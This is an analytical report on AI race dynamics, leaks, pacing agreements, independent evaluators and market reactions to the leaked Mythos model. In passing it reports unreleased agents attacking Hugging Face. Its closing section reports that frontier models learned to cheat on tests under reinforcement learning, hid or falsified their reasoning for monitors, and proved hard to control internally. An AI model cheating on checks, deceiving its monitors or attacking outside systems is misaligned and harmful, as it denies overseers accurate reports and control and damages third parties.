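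To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation matched the human results best when it included a lot of random behaviour, so it explains the general pattern better than it explains individual choices.

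The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about AI companies. Players who were behind had a simple financial reason to choose Unsafe, because a loser earned more that way and could not suffer a setback. A player sure to lose should have chosen Unsafe in every round, even without any fear of falling behind. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Since each choice depended on everything that had happened before it, the regressions can't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

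The experiment's most important limit for understanding leaks is that every player could always see the state of the race. It compared players who were ahead with players who were behind, but it had no group that didn't know its position. A test closer to a leak would hide progress from both players, then reveal it to some pairs partway through.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with language models as players. The models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind, and some recalled the rules well but kept track of the race poorly. A developer that simulates its rivals with such models could get a different answer from each model.

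### Which leaks should lower safety investment

A leak usually reveals one developer's progress and not the other's, a case that neither model covers. They still suggest which developer is likely to react, and in which direction. In the model with luck, the same close and lopsided races lead to these safety levels:

| Race | Leader's safety level | Follower's safety level |
|---|---|---|
| Close, m = 5 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
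| Lopsided, m = 5 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Close, m = 10 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Lopsided, m = 10 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

The size of the gap between two developers strongly affects the leader's safety level but hardly affects the follower's. A leak from the company in second place could therefore do the most damage, because it can show the leader that its lead is smaller than it thought. If the leak shows that a feared competitor is struggling, the leader can test for longer.

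A leak from the leader has a less direct effect, because the follower learns where it stands but the leader learns nothing new about the follower. If the follower learns it is close, the leader should expect more competition and may cut its own testing in advance. If the follower learns it is far behind, it will probably compete less, but the leader can relax only if it knows how large the gap is. The leader is therefore more likely to respond to a small gap than to a large one.

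Some leaks should make little difference to safety. In Armstrong's model with public capabilities, the winner's safety level depends only on its lead over the second-placed team, so news that the fourth-placed team has overtaken the third has no effect. Learning that a lead is smaller than expected also has no effect if the lead is still large enough for complete safety.

Leaked methods could lower safety investment even if they don't reveal who is ahead. A working method removes uncertainty about how to make progress, so it probably makes the race more decisive. If decisiveness (m) rose from 2 to 10, the risk would go from zero to 74% in the close race and from 3% to 38% in the lopsided race. This extends the model, which keeps decisiveness fixed during a race, but it suggests that learning that a method works could be more dangerous than learning a rival's position.

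Leaks can also affect safety investment by revealing how careful a competitor is. In the experiment, players responded more clearly to a rival's Unsafe choice than to their own position. A leaked memo about a company skipping its safety tests might therefore lead others to skip theirs, while one about unusually thorough tests could have the opposite effect. Under the 2018 essay's rule, the more careful a rival is, the less a developer loses if that rival wins, so it has less reason to cut its own precautions.

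Leaked evidence of danger could frighten a developer into more testing, or it could set off a pursuit that raises the overall risk of an accident, as in Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. An exciting leak could also attract new competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which spreading a fixed pool of resources across more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. New entrants could therefore lower safety across the industry even if no existing developer changed its plans.

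All these effects shrink when developers have less to lose by coming second. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to Armstrong's model a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms pledge half, and regard the donated money as 20% as bad as a disaster, enmity of 0.8 has the same effect in the model as enmity of 0.44 without the pledge. The leader's safety level then reaches 1 in the lopsided race, but in the close race it rises only from 0.125 to 0.225, which is still very dangerous. Bova and colleagues also found that firms would rarely want to withdraw from such an agreement after learning each other's capabilities, so a leak would be unlikely to break it.

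### Evidence from AI companies

There appears to be no documented case of an AI leak raising or lowering a developer's spending on safety. Developers don't regularly publish what they spend on safety or how long they had planned to test a model before a leak.

Some companies' safety policies do, however, take competitors' actions into account. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Under this wording, a leak about an unreleased model would not be enough to justify an adjustment.

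Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic aims to follow the ambitious measures where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

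A leak could affect that confidence. If leaked documents showed that a competitor had quietly abandoned its protections, Anthropic would have less reason to follow the stricter measures. But the February change came a month before the Mythos draft became public, so that leak can't have caused it. The policies show that both companies expect competitors to influence their safety decisions, but they aren't evidence that a leak has already done so.

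## Hidden progress and agreements to slow down

A developer that will slow down only if its competitors do needs some way to find out whether they have, and secrecy makes that harder. In the models of a single contest, secrecy often makes developers more careful, because nobody learns that a rival is close. But in a race that goes on for years, a developer may hold back because it expects competitors to notice and respond if it speeds up, and secrecy weakens that deterrent.

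### The proposals of 2026

Pacing means holding capability work to a speed that safety work can match. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the letter. By mid-September it had 1,386 signatures.

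OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of the signatories. In early September he published his view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself.

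On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His two reasons for slowing down were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not give the Navier–Stokes rumour as a reason.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments try to reach a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

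*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours. An endorsement on social media does not commit them to anything. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That is a stronger signal because delaying a share sale can cost a company money, though a company can have several reasons for the delay.

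Critics suspected the companies of protecting themselves. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. A slowdown would most benefit whichever company was ahead when it began. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

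Others objected that China would not slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave this as the reason the United States couldn't pause. Amodei partly agreed, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers.

Other critics thought the plans were too weak. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing laws that included a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with parts of this in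 *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but called the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

### When two firms would slow down by choice

Twelve days after Amodei's first essay, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh completed *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which asks when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without government intervention. Their model works as follows:

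- Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. It stands for the state of safety research and of society's preparations.
- When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms are exposed to a disaster that would end their profits permanently. The risk continues during a pause, until the threshold catches up.
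- A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β. It discounts future profits at rate r.

For an example, let g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, in arbitrary units of time, and let the hazard λ be the same at any distance above the threshold. A hazard of 0.75 means a 53% chance of disaster within one unit of time. If both firms start level on the threshold and pace along it forever, there is never a disaster, and each firm's discounted profits are:

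P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4

If both race forever, profits grow faster but end with the disaster:

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / 2.75 = 0.364

Both firms would rather pace, but whether they do depends on the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are three cases. In an equilibrium, each firm's plan depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold, and neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan.

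| Hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; lasting pacing from a level start is impossible |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing from every position |

When the hazard is low, a firm that races alone earns at least R whatever its rival does. R is then larger than P, so a firm gains by breaking any promise to pace. When the hazard is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the safe interval is worth more than the lost ground.

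In the middle case, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, the leader gains lasting safety. But if the rival never stops racing, the leader earns 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. Even this small loss is enough to keep both firms racing.

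In the model's pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its advantage by holding back while the follower races until it catches up. Amodei, by contrast, had described coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The result also bears on the charge that pacing protects incumbents, but the model has only two firms, so it can't show whether they would use the rules to keep out a third.

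Starting late also makes pacing harder. If both firms are already above the threshold, they have to pause, and they bear the risk while they wait. In the example, two evenly matched firms would wait up to 0.085 units of time for safety to catch up, but they would rather race on than wait any longer.

### How a hidden lead breaks an agreement

In the model so far, each firm can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then add a simple version of the internal-deployment gap, in which a new capability stays inside the firm for a fixed lag, L, before deployment. During the lag, the capability produces neither profit nor risk, and the rival can't observe it.

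Suppose the firms have agreed to pace, and one of them secretly races. Its rival keeps pacing for the whole lag, then sees the first result and starts racing too. The response comes too late to undo the damage. The cheat has gained a lead of (1 − g)L, and because no firm can go faster than speed 1, it keeps that lead until disaster strikes. With a constant hazard, the payoff from cheating is:

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫ᴸ^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds

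The first term covers the time when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. With the example's numbers and a hazard of 0.75, the formula reduces to:

B(L) = 0.444 − 0.081 × e^(−2.25L)

| Lag before the rival finds out | Payoff from cheating | Payoff from pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.364 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 0.380 | 0.400 |
| 0.2 | 0.393 | 0.400 |
| 0.27 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
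| 0.3 | 0.403 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.436 | 0.400 |

The agreement can hold if the lag is 0.27 or less. At a lag of 0.27, the secret head start makes the cheating firm's later profits about 14% higher than if both firms had started racing together, which is just enough to make up for the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that a critical lag of this kind exists whenever the hazard is in the middle range. The critical lag gets longer as the hazard grows, from 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6 to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9 in the example. Firms can't sustain pacing below the middle range, however short the lag, and can sustain it above that range, however long the lag. Better information about rivals is therefore useful only when developers believe AI is dangerous enough to justify restraint but not so dangerous that they would show restraint anyway.

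Even then, a short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. The paper also proves that joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so two firms that can see each other's progress perfectly may still race because each expects the other to.

The weakest part of this extension is its assumption that hidden models do nothing until release. Unreleased models attacked Hugging Face, and developers use their internal models to build the next ones. If a secret lead helps a firm develop its next models faster, the temptation to cheat is probably greater than in the paper, and the longest lag an agreement could survive is shorter.

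### Leaks as a way of catching cheats

The paper doesn't model leaks, so this paragraph extends its argument. The payoff from cheating depends on how long the rival remains unaware, so a leak that exposes a secret race before the rival would otherwise have noticed has the same effect as a shorter detection lag. Fear of such a leak could deter a firm from cheating.

The leaks would have to be frequent, though. At a lag of 0.5, cheating yields 0.418 and the agreement fails without leaks. If leaks come at random moments, pacing becomes worthwhile only when a cheating developer has about a 67% chance of being found out before the lag is over. If every leak came as soon as the cheating began, a one-third chance would be enough. Late leaks deter very little because the developer has already built up most of its lead.

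Accidental leaks seem unlikely to reveal that an AI company is secretly breaking an agreement to slow down. Anthropic's leaks of March 2026 resulted from carelessness with a website and a software package, and a company planning to break an agreement would presumably tighten its security first. Accidental leaks therefore expose careless companies more often than dishonest ones. A long period without leaks is also poor evidence that everyone is keeping the agreement.

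Leaks also often lack the information needed to check compliance with a pacing agreement. Such an agreement limits how fast capabilities advance, but a leaked benchmark score only shows how capable a model was on one date. Competitors learned from the Mythos draft that Anthropic had a stronger model. To judge whether Anthropic had moved faster than some agreed rate, they would also have needed to know what it had internally six months or a year earlier.

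False alarms are a more serious problem. In the paper, pacing survives in the middle range because each firm threatens to race forever after any departure, a strategy economists call a grim trigger. The threat does no harm there because firms observe each other late but accurately, so they never see a departure that didn't happen. Rumours are less reliable. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating, then sees a leak that is six times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it isn't. The developer should raise its estimate to only 24%, so about three in four such leaks would be false alarms.

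With a lag of 0.2, cheating is worth 0.393 to a firm and pacing is stable. If false rumours arrive at random and each one starts a permanent race, firms expect the agreement to end sooner, so keeping it is worth less to them. Once the chance of a false rumour over a period the length of the lag reaches about 16%, keeping the agreement is worth only 0.391, and a firm does better by cheating. Frequent false rumours could therefore destroy an agreement before any of them starts a race.

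OpenAI acted on the Navier–Stokes rumour five days before it learned the truth. No pacing agreement existed then, but if one had, companies following a grim trigger strategy, which permanently ends cooperation after one apparent violation, would have started racing before anyone could correct the rumour.

A developer could avoid this by waiting for confirmation, but the delay adds to the lag. If checking a rumour takes 0.1 units of time, a lag of 0.2 becomes 0.3, and the table above shows that cheating then does slightly better than pacing. A milder response, such as speeding up a little until the facts are clear, might work better, but it would also punish real cheats less. A company that wanted to leave an agreement could also spread a rumour about its competitor and use it as an excuse.

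### Regular reports from inside

Fudenberg and Koh conclude from their result that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and follow its research as it happens. Amodei had called such evaluators the key step in making any promise to pace development verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks.

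On 15 October, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Three weeks later, the team published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

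A pacing agreement would need this information, and a leaked draft could hardly supply it, because estimating speed takes many months of data. The wide range is a problem, however, because evaluators who can't distinguish a 30% increase from a tripling could miss a moderate breach or report one that hadn't happened. In the worked example, a firm that cheats moves exactly twice as fast as one that keeps its promise. Regular reports would produce false alarms too, but evaluators can at least publish their range of uncertainty, which a rumour lacks.

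Inside access also lets evaluators correct a company's account. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and allowed that it might have passed that point. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

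The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. A leak can reveal progress much sooner, as when Fortune published the Mythos story within a day or so of finding the files. But nobody can predict when the next accidental leak will happen, whereas an agreement can be designed around a known delay. If every company reported its internal results each quarter, as Charnock and colleagues have proposed, a company that broke the agreement could hide its progress for a few months at most.

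Publishing evidence about a developer's progress can also help its competitors. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made these cuts and whether its findings depended on them.

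The assessment may be useful for pacing even with the cuts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm needs to know only how far its rival has progressed, not how. A trusted evaluator could confirm that a company had kept to the agreed speed without revealing its methods. An accidental leak isn't filtered this way, so it may expose a working technique along with the company's progress, as the Claude Code leak did. A published verdict can still provoke competitors, since "twice as fast" is news about a rival's position whether it comes from a leak or an evaluator.

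If the evidence stays private, competitors can rely on it only if they trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that they shouldn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority matters most for agreements to slow down, because a company about to break one could end the evaluators' access, although doing so openly would warn its competitors.

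When Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture in September, it acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). METR's assessment also covered only Anthropic, while a pacing agreement would need comparable information about every company that joined.

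## The Mythos leak and public expectations

Investors' reactions to the Mythos leak are easier to study than a rival's private decisions, because share prices are public. Release dates are public too, and they allow a simple test of whether the leak sped OpenAI up, since the leak cannot have caused anything the company did before 26 March 2026.

### The evening of 26 March

Security researchers Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge separately found unpublished files in Anthropic's open data store, which held nearly 3,000 of them. *Fortune* published Nolan's story about the files at 10:27 p.m. New York time on Thursday 26 March.

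Besides giving the test scores and the release plan, the draft said that Anthropic had finished training Mythos. The model belonged to a new tier named Capybara, larger and more expensive than the Opus models, which had been the company's best. Investors worried about the draft's claim that Mythos was far ahead of every other model in cybersecurity, and its warning that a wave of similar models would soon exploit software flaws faster than defenders could cope with.

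When Anthropic confirmed the model to Fortune, a company spokesperson called it "a step change" but did not repeat the claim that it was far ahead of other companies' models. Investors' only source for that claim was a marketing draft.

### Cybersecurity shares on 27 March

US markets had closed before the story appeared, so Friday morning was investors' first chance to trade on it. Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026) gives prices from 15:15 GMT, less than two hours into the session. Shares in five cybersecurity companies had fallen by then: CrowdStrike by 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks by 5.5%, Zscaler by 5.6%, Netskope by 6.3% and Tenable by 8.3%.

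Later figures showed slightly larger losses. The news site NCT, citing CNBC, reported that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto, Zscaler and SentinelOne fell roughly 6%, and Tenable 9%. The iShares Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares across the industry, lost 4.5%.

Some of this decline had nothing to do with Anthropic. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.7% that day and the Nasdaq composite fell 2.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026). Reuters' *US stocks hit lowest close in over six months* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to the war with Iran and reports that US crude oil rose 5.5% during the day. The S&P 500 had also fallen 1.7% on Thursday, before the leak was reported, according to CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street cops biggest fall since Iran conflict as Nasdaq enters correction* (2026).

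Economists handle this problem by estimating how much a share's price would have moved without the news and subtracting that from the actual move. If the cybersecurity fund normally moves in line with the Nasdaq, it would have lost about 2.1% anyway, which leaves 2.4 percentage points that could be due to the leak. If it normally moves one and a half times as much as the Nasdaq, the market accounts for 3.2 points and 1.3 remain.

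Reuters also reported renewed selling of software shares in general, which makes the remainder harder to interpret. Security companies may have fallen along with other software companies. But the leak may have caused part of the software sell-off, in which case subtracting the sell-off would hide some of the leak's effect.

The investment bank Berenberg thought investors had overreacted. In a note quoted by Sharecast, it wrote that the functions were not new in principle, because Claude already helped programmers find flaws in their code. Berenberg put this kind of work at about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. Most security companies sell something else, such as firewalls that protect running systems. The bank considered the news bad for vulnerability-management specialists such as Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, but called the wider sell-off "harsh". Tenable's shares did fall further than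 those of the big security companies, so investors seem to have drawn the same distinction, but they also sold shares in companies that the news threatened much less.

Berenberg reasoned better about the market than about the model. It expected incremental advances and wrote that Anthropic had not officially confirmed anything, although the Fortune story included Anthropic's confirmation. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

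Security firms still disagreed about how new this ability was. AISLE found that small, freely available models could detect several of the bugs Anthropic highlighted. However, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reports that AISLE had given the models the sections of code it already knew contained the bugs. Spencer Whitman of Gray Swan, another security firm, said the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines of code and proving that an attacker could use them. He said Mythos had reportedly done both by itself.

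### The official announcement and the May rally

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April contained much better evidence than the leaked draft, but the market's reaction was less clear. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto were among the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. Inshorts' *CrowdStrike, Palo Alto jump on Anthropic AI partnership* (2026) reports that by 8 April CrowdStrike's shares had gained 6.2% and Palo Alto's nearly 5%. It also mentions overnight gains after news of a ceasefire between the United States and Iran.

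On 9 April CrowdStrike's shares fell 7.5%, more than they had just gained, and Zscaler's fell 11.4%. The wider market rose that day, so a general decline can't explain the losses. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* notes that news reports blamed the Mythos announcement. But the announcement was two days old by then. CRN also mentions that analysts had recently disagreed about whether AI would help or hurt Zscaler.

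An earlier sell-off offers another comparison. On 20 February Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. Security shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). The table sets the episodes side by side, with the gains of the first three weeks of May from Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Was Supposed To End Cybersecurity* (2026):

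| Company | 20–24 February, after a product launch | 27 March, after the leak | 9 April, after the announcement | 1–21 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | −17% | −6% | −7.5% | +46% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −9% | −6% | −3.9% | +38% |
| Zscaler | −11% | −6% | −11.4% | +33% |
| SentinelOne | −6% | −6% | −5.4% | +27% |

Investors sold shares in the same companies whether or not Anthropic had chosen to release the news. The February falls cover several days of trading, so they aren't directly comparable with the single days in March and April, but the figures give no sign that an accidental disclosure alarmed investors more than a planned one. Investors seem to have reacted to what Anthropic's models could do, however they found out.

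Isolating the effect of the accident would require comparing market reactions to the same news released by accident and by choice. The leaked draft contained unverified claims, while the April announcement included specific vulnerabilities and listed well-known partners. Investors also already knew about Mythos by April, so prices should have responded only to new information. A small reaction in April could mean that the announcement was unimportant or that the leak had already moved the price.

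It is also unclear what would have happened without the leak, because Anthropic has not published its original timetable. If Anthropic had made the same announcement on the same day anyway, the leak only meant that investors learned about Mythos 12 days early. But Anthropic may have changed its timetable because of the leak.

By the end of May, the largest security companies had more than recovered. CrowdStrike's shares rose 64% during the month and Palo Alto's rose 57%, and both reached record prices, according to a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF rose 37% in May, which left it up 23% for the year, so it must have been down about 10% for the year at the end of April. Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities said that people "came to their senses" and realised that AI might create more demand for security.

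Benzinga's headline credits Mythos with triggering the rally, but the article gives at least as much support to another cause, the security company Fortinet's earnings report. On 7 May Fortinet reported quarterly revenue of $1.85 billion, above the $1.73 billion analysts had expected, and raised its forecast because of demand from AI data centres. Its shares rose 20% the next day, and Klein said the report brought investors back to the sector.

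Some companies missed the recovery. Zscaler's shares fell 32% in one day in late May after a weak revenue forecast, and more than a third of the companies in the Global X fund were still down for the year. Rapid7, one of the vulnerability specialists that Berenberg had singled out, was among the worst performers. Because there was so much other news in between, late-May prices don't show whether investors had misjudged Mythos in March.

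### Whether the leak sped up OpenAI

On Tuesday 24 March, two days before the leak, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company had finished initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud. The Information reported that he had also given up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centres. OpenAI would close its video app, Sora, which employees had complained was using scarce computing power.

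The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reports that Altman expected the model to be ready in "a few weeks". The newsletter The Innermost Loop carried the news in *Welcome to March 25, 2026* (2026), the day before the Mythos leak, so the early date doesn't depend on later recollection.

In his memo, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stepped back from overseeing safety and moved computing power to the company's next model. He sent it before the leak of its rival's powerful model, so the leak can't have caused these changes. If he had sent it on 28 March, within two days of the leak, it would have looked like strong evidence that the leak had made OpenAI race. The memo also doesn't prove that OpenAI invested less in safety, because a team can report to someone else and keep the same staff and budget.

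Altman addressed the memo to employees, so its publication was also an accidental capability leak, unless OpenAI wanted it to reach reporters. The published memo let Anthropic read about Spud before OpenAI could read about Mythos.

OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), 30 days after the memo. If Altman's "few weeks" meant three to five, OpenAI was already aiming for a release between 14 and 28 April before it could have read the leaked draft. The leak might have moved the release by a few days within that range, but so might other events. For example, Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* points out that GPT-5.5 came just one week after Anthropic's latest public model.

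OpenAI's cybersecurity products are harder to place, because some of them came soon after both the leak and the announcement:

| Date (2026) | OpenAI's action | Could the leak have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Starts its Trusted Access for Cyber programme | No |
| 24 March | Tells staff about Spud | No |
| 9 April | Is finalising a cybersecurity product, according to Axios | Possibly, but an earlier plan is likelier |
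| 14 April | Announces GPT-5.4-Cyber and expands the programme | Perhaps the timing |
| 23 April | Releases GPT-5.5 | At most the exact date |
| 7 May | Begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | Perhaps the timing |

Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) appeared two days after Anthropic's announcement. Its first version reported that OpenAI would release its new model, Spud, only to selected companies, which would have meant OpenAI was copying Anthropic's approach. Axios then corrected the story to say that the restricted product was separate from Spud.

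OpenAI could hardly have started and nearly finished a product in the two days after the announcement. It had had two weeks since the leak, which might be enough to adapt an existing model. But in February OpenAI had already offered members of its access programme "even more cyber capable or permissive models". The simplest explanation is that it was carrying out a plan it already had.

GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests from security professionals. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents it as preparation for the company's own stronger models and doesn't mention Mythos. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, still took the model as OpenAI's answer to Mythos.

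A remark by the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin supports Willison. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Matin says that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. This sounds like criticism of Anthropic, which had given Mythos to about 40 organisations of its own choosing. Matin was probably responding to Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, which named its main partners, rather than to the leaked draft, which mentioned only early access for organisations in general. His remark is evidence about how OpenAI promoted its product, but it is little evidence about when the company started building it.

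OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber three weeks later. In a 30 April post that Neowin reproduces, Altman had promised to begin the rollout within days. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The release gave more defenders access to an existing ability, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI had sped up its research.

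Test results from the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the two companies had been close all along. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step corporate cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. That difference could easily be luck, since two models that each had a 25% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least one success in about 79% of such comparisons. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos on a range of shorter hacking exercises.

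When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after 16 days. It couldn't have trained such a model from scratch even in the four weeks since the leak, so both companies must have been developing these abilities in parallel. Anyone who took the leaked draft to mean that Anthropic was far ahead of OpenAI's unreleased work was misled, though Anthropic may have been right about every model it could test.

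OpenAI also had plenty of reason to hurry without a leak. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in December 2025 in response to growing competition and postponed other projects. OpenAI executives later used the same phrase about Anthropic's rise, which had led them to concentrate on business customers. One leaked draft could have added only a little to this pressure, and the release dates show no clear sign that it did.

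### Q* and the model that followed

The Q* reports of November 2023 gave competitors much less information. Apart from the disputed warning to OpenAI's board, they revealed only the project's name and its connection to mathematical reasoning. They included no test scores, release date or document that outsiders could inspect.

A year later OpenAI was promoting o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, which Fortune has since called "paradigm-setting". The rumours were right about the general direction, since reasoning became central to the next generation of models, but they were a poor guide to what would happen next. OpenAI sold o1 to the public as an ordinary product, and a competitor that had taken the rumours as a sign of imminent superhuman AI would have badly misjudged its position.

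Expectations could also grow unchecked for longer after the Q* reports than after the Mythos leak. Anthropic published detailed evidence about Mythos within 12 days. After the Q* reports, the public waited many months for o1, a model it could compare with the rumour, and even then could not tell how much of o1 came from Q*. Such rumours look more accurate in hindsight than they were, because people remember the ones that a later product seemed to confirm.

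### The staff worries of November 2026

Reports that AI company employees feared their own unreleased models began with one article Mills published in Axios on 24 November 2026, so later headlines that repeat it add no new evidence.

Mills's sources said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that the strongest models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They gave two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat when cheating scores higher. And the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

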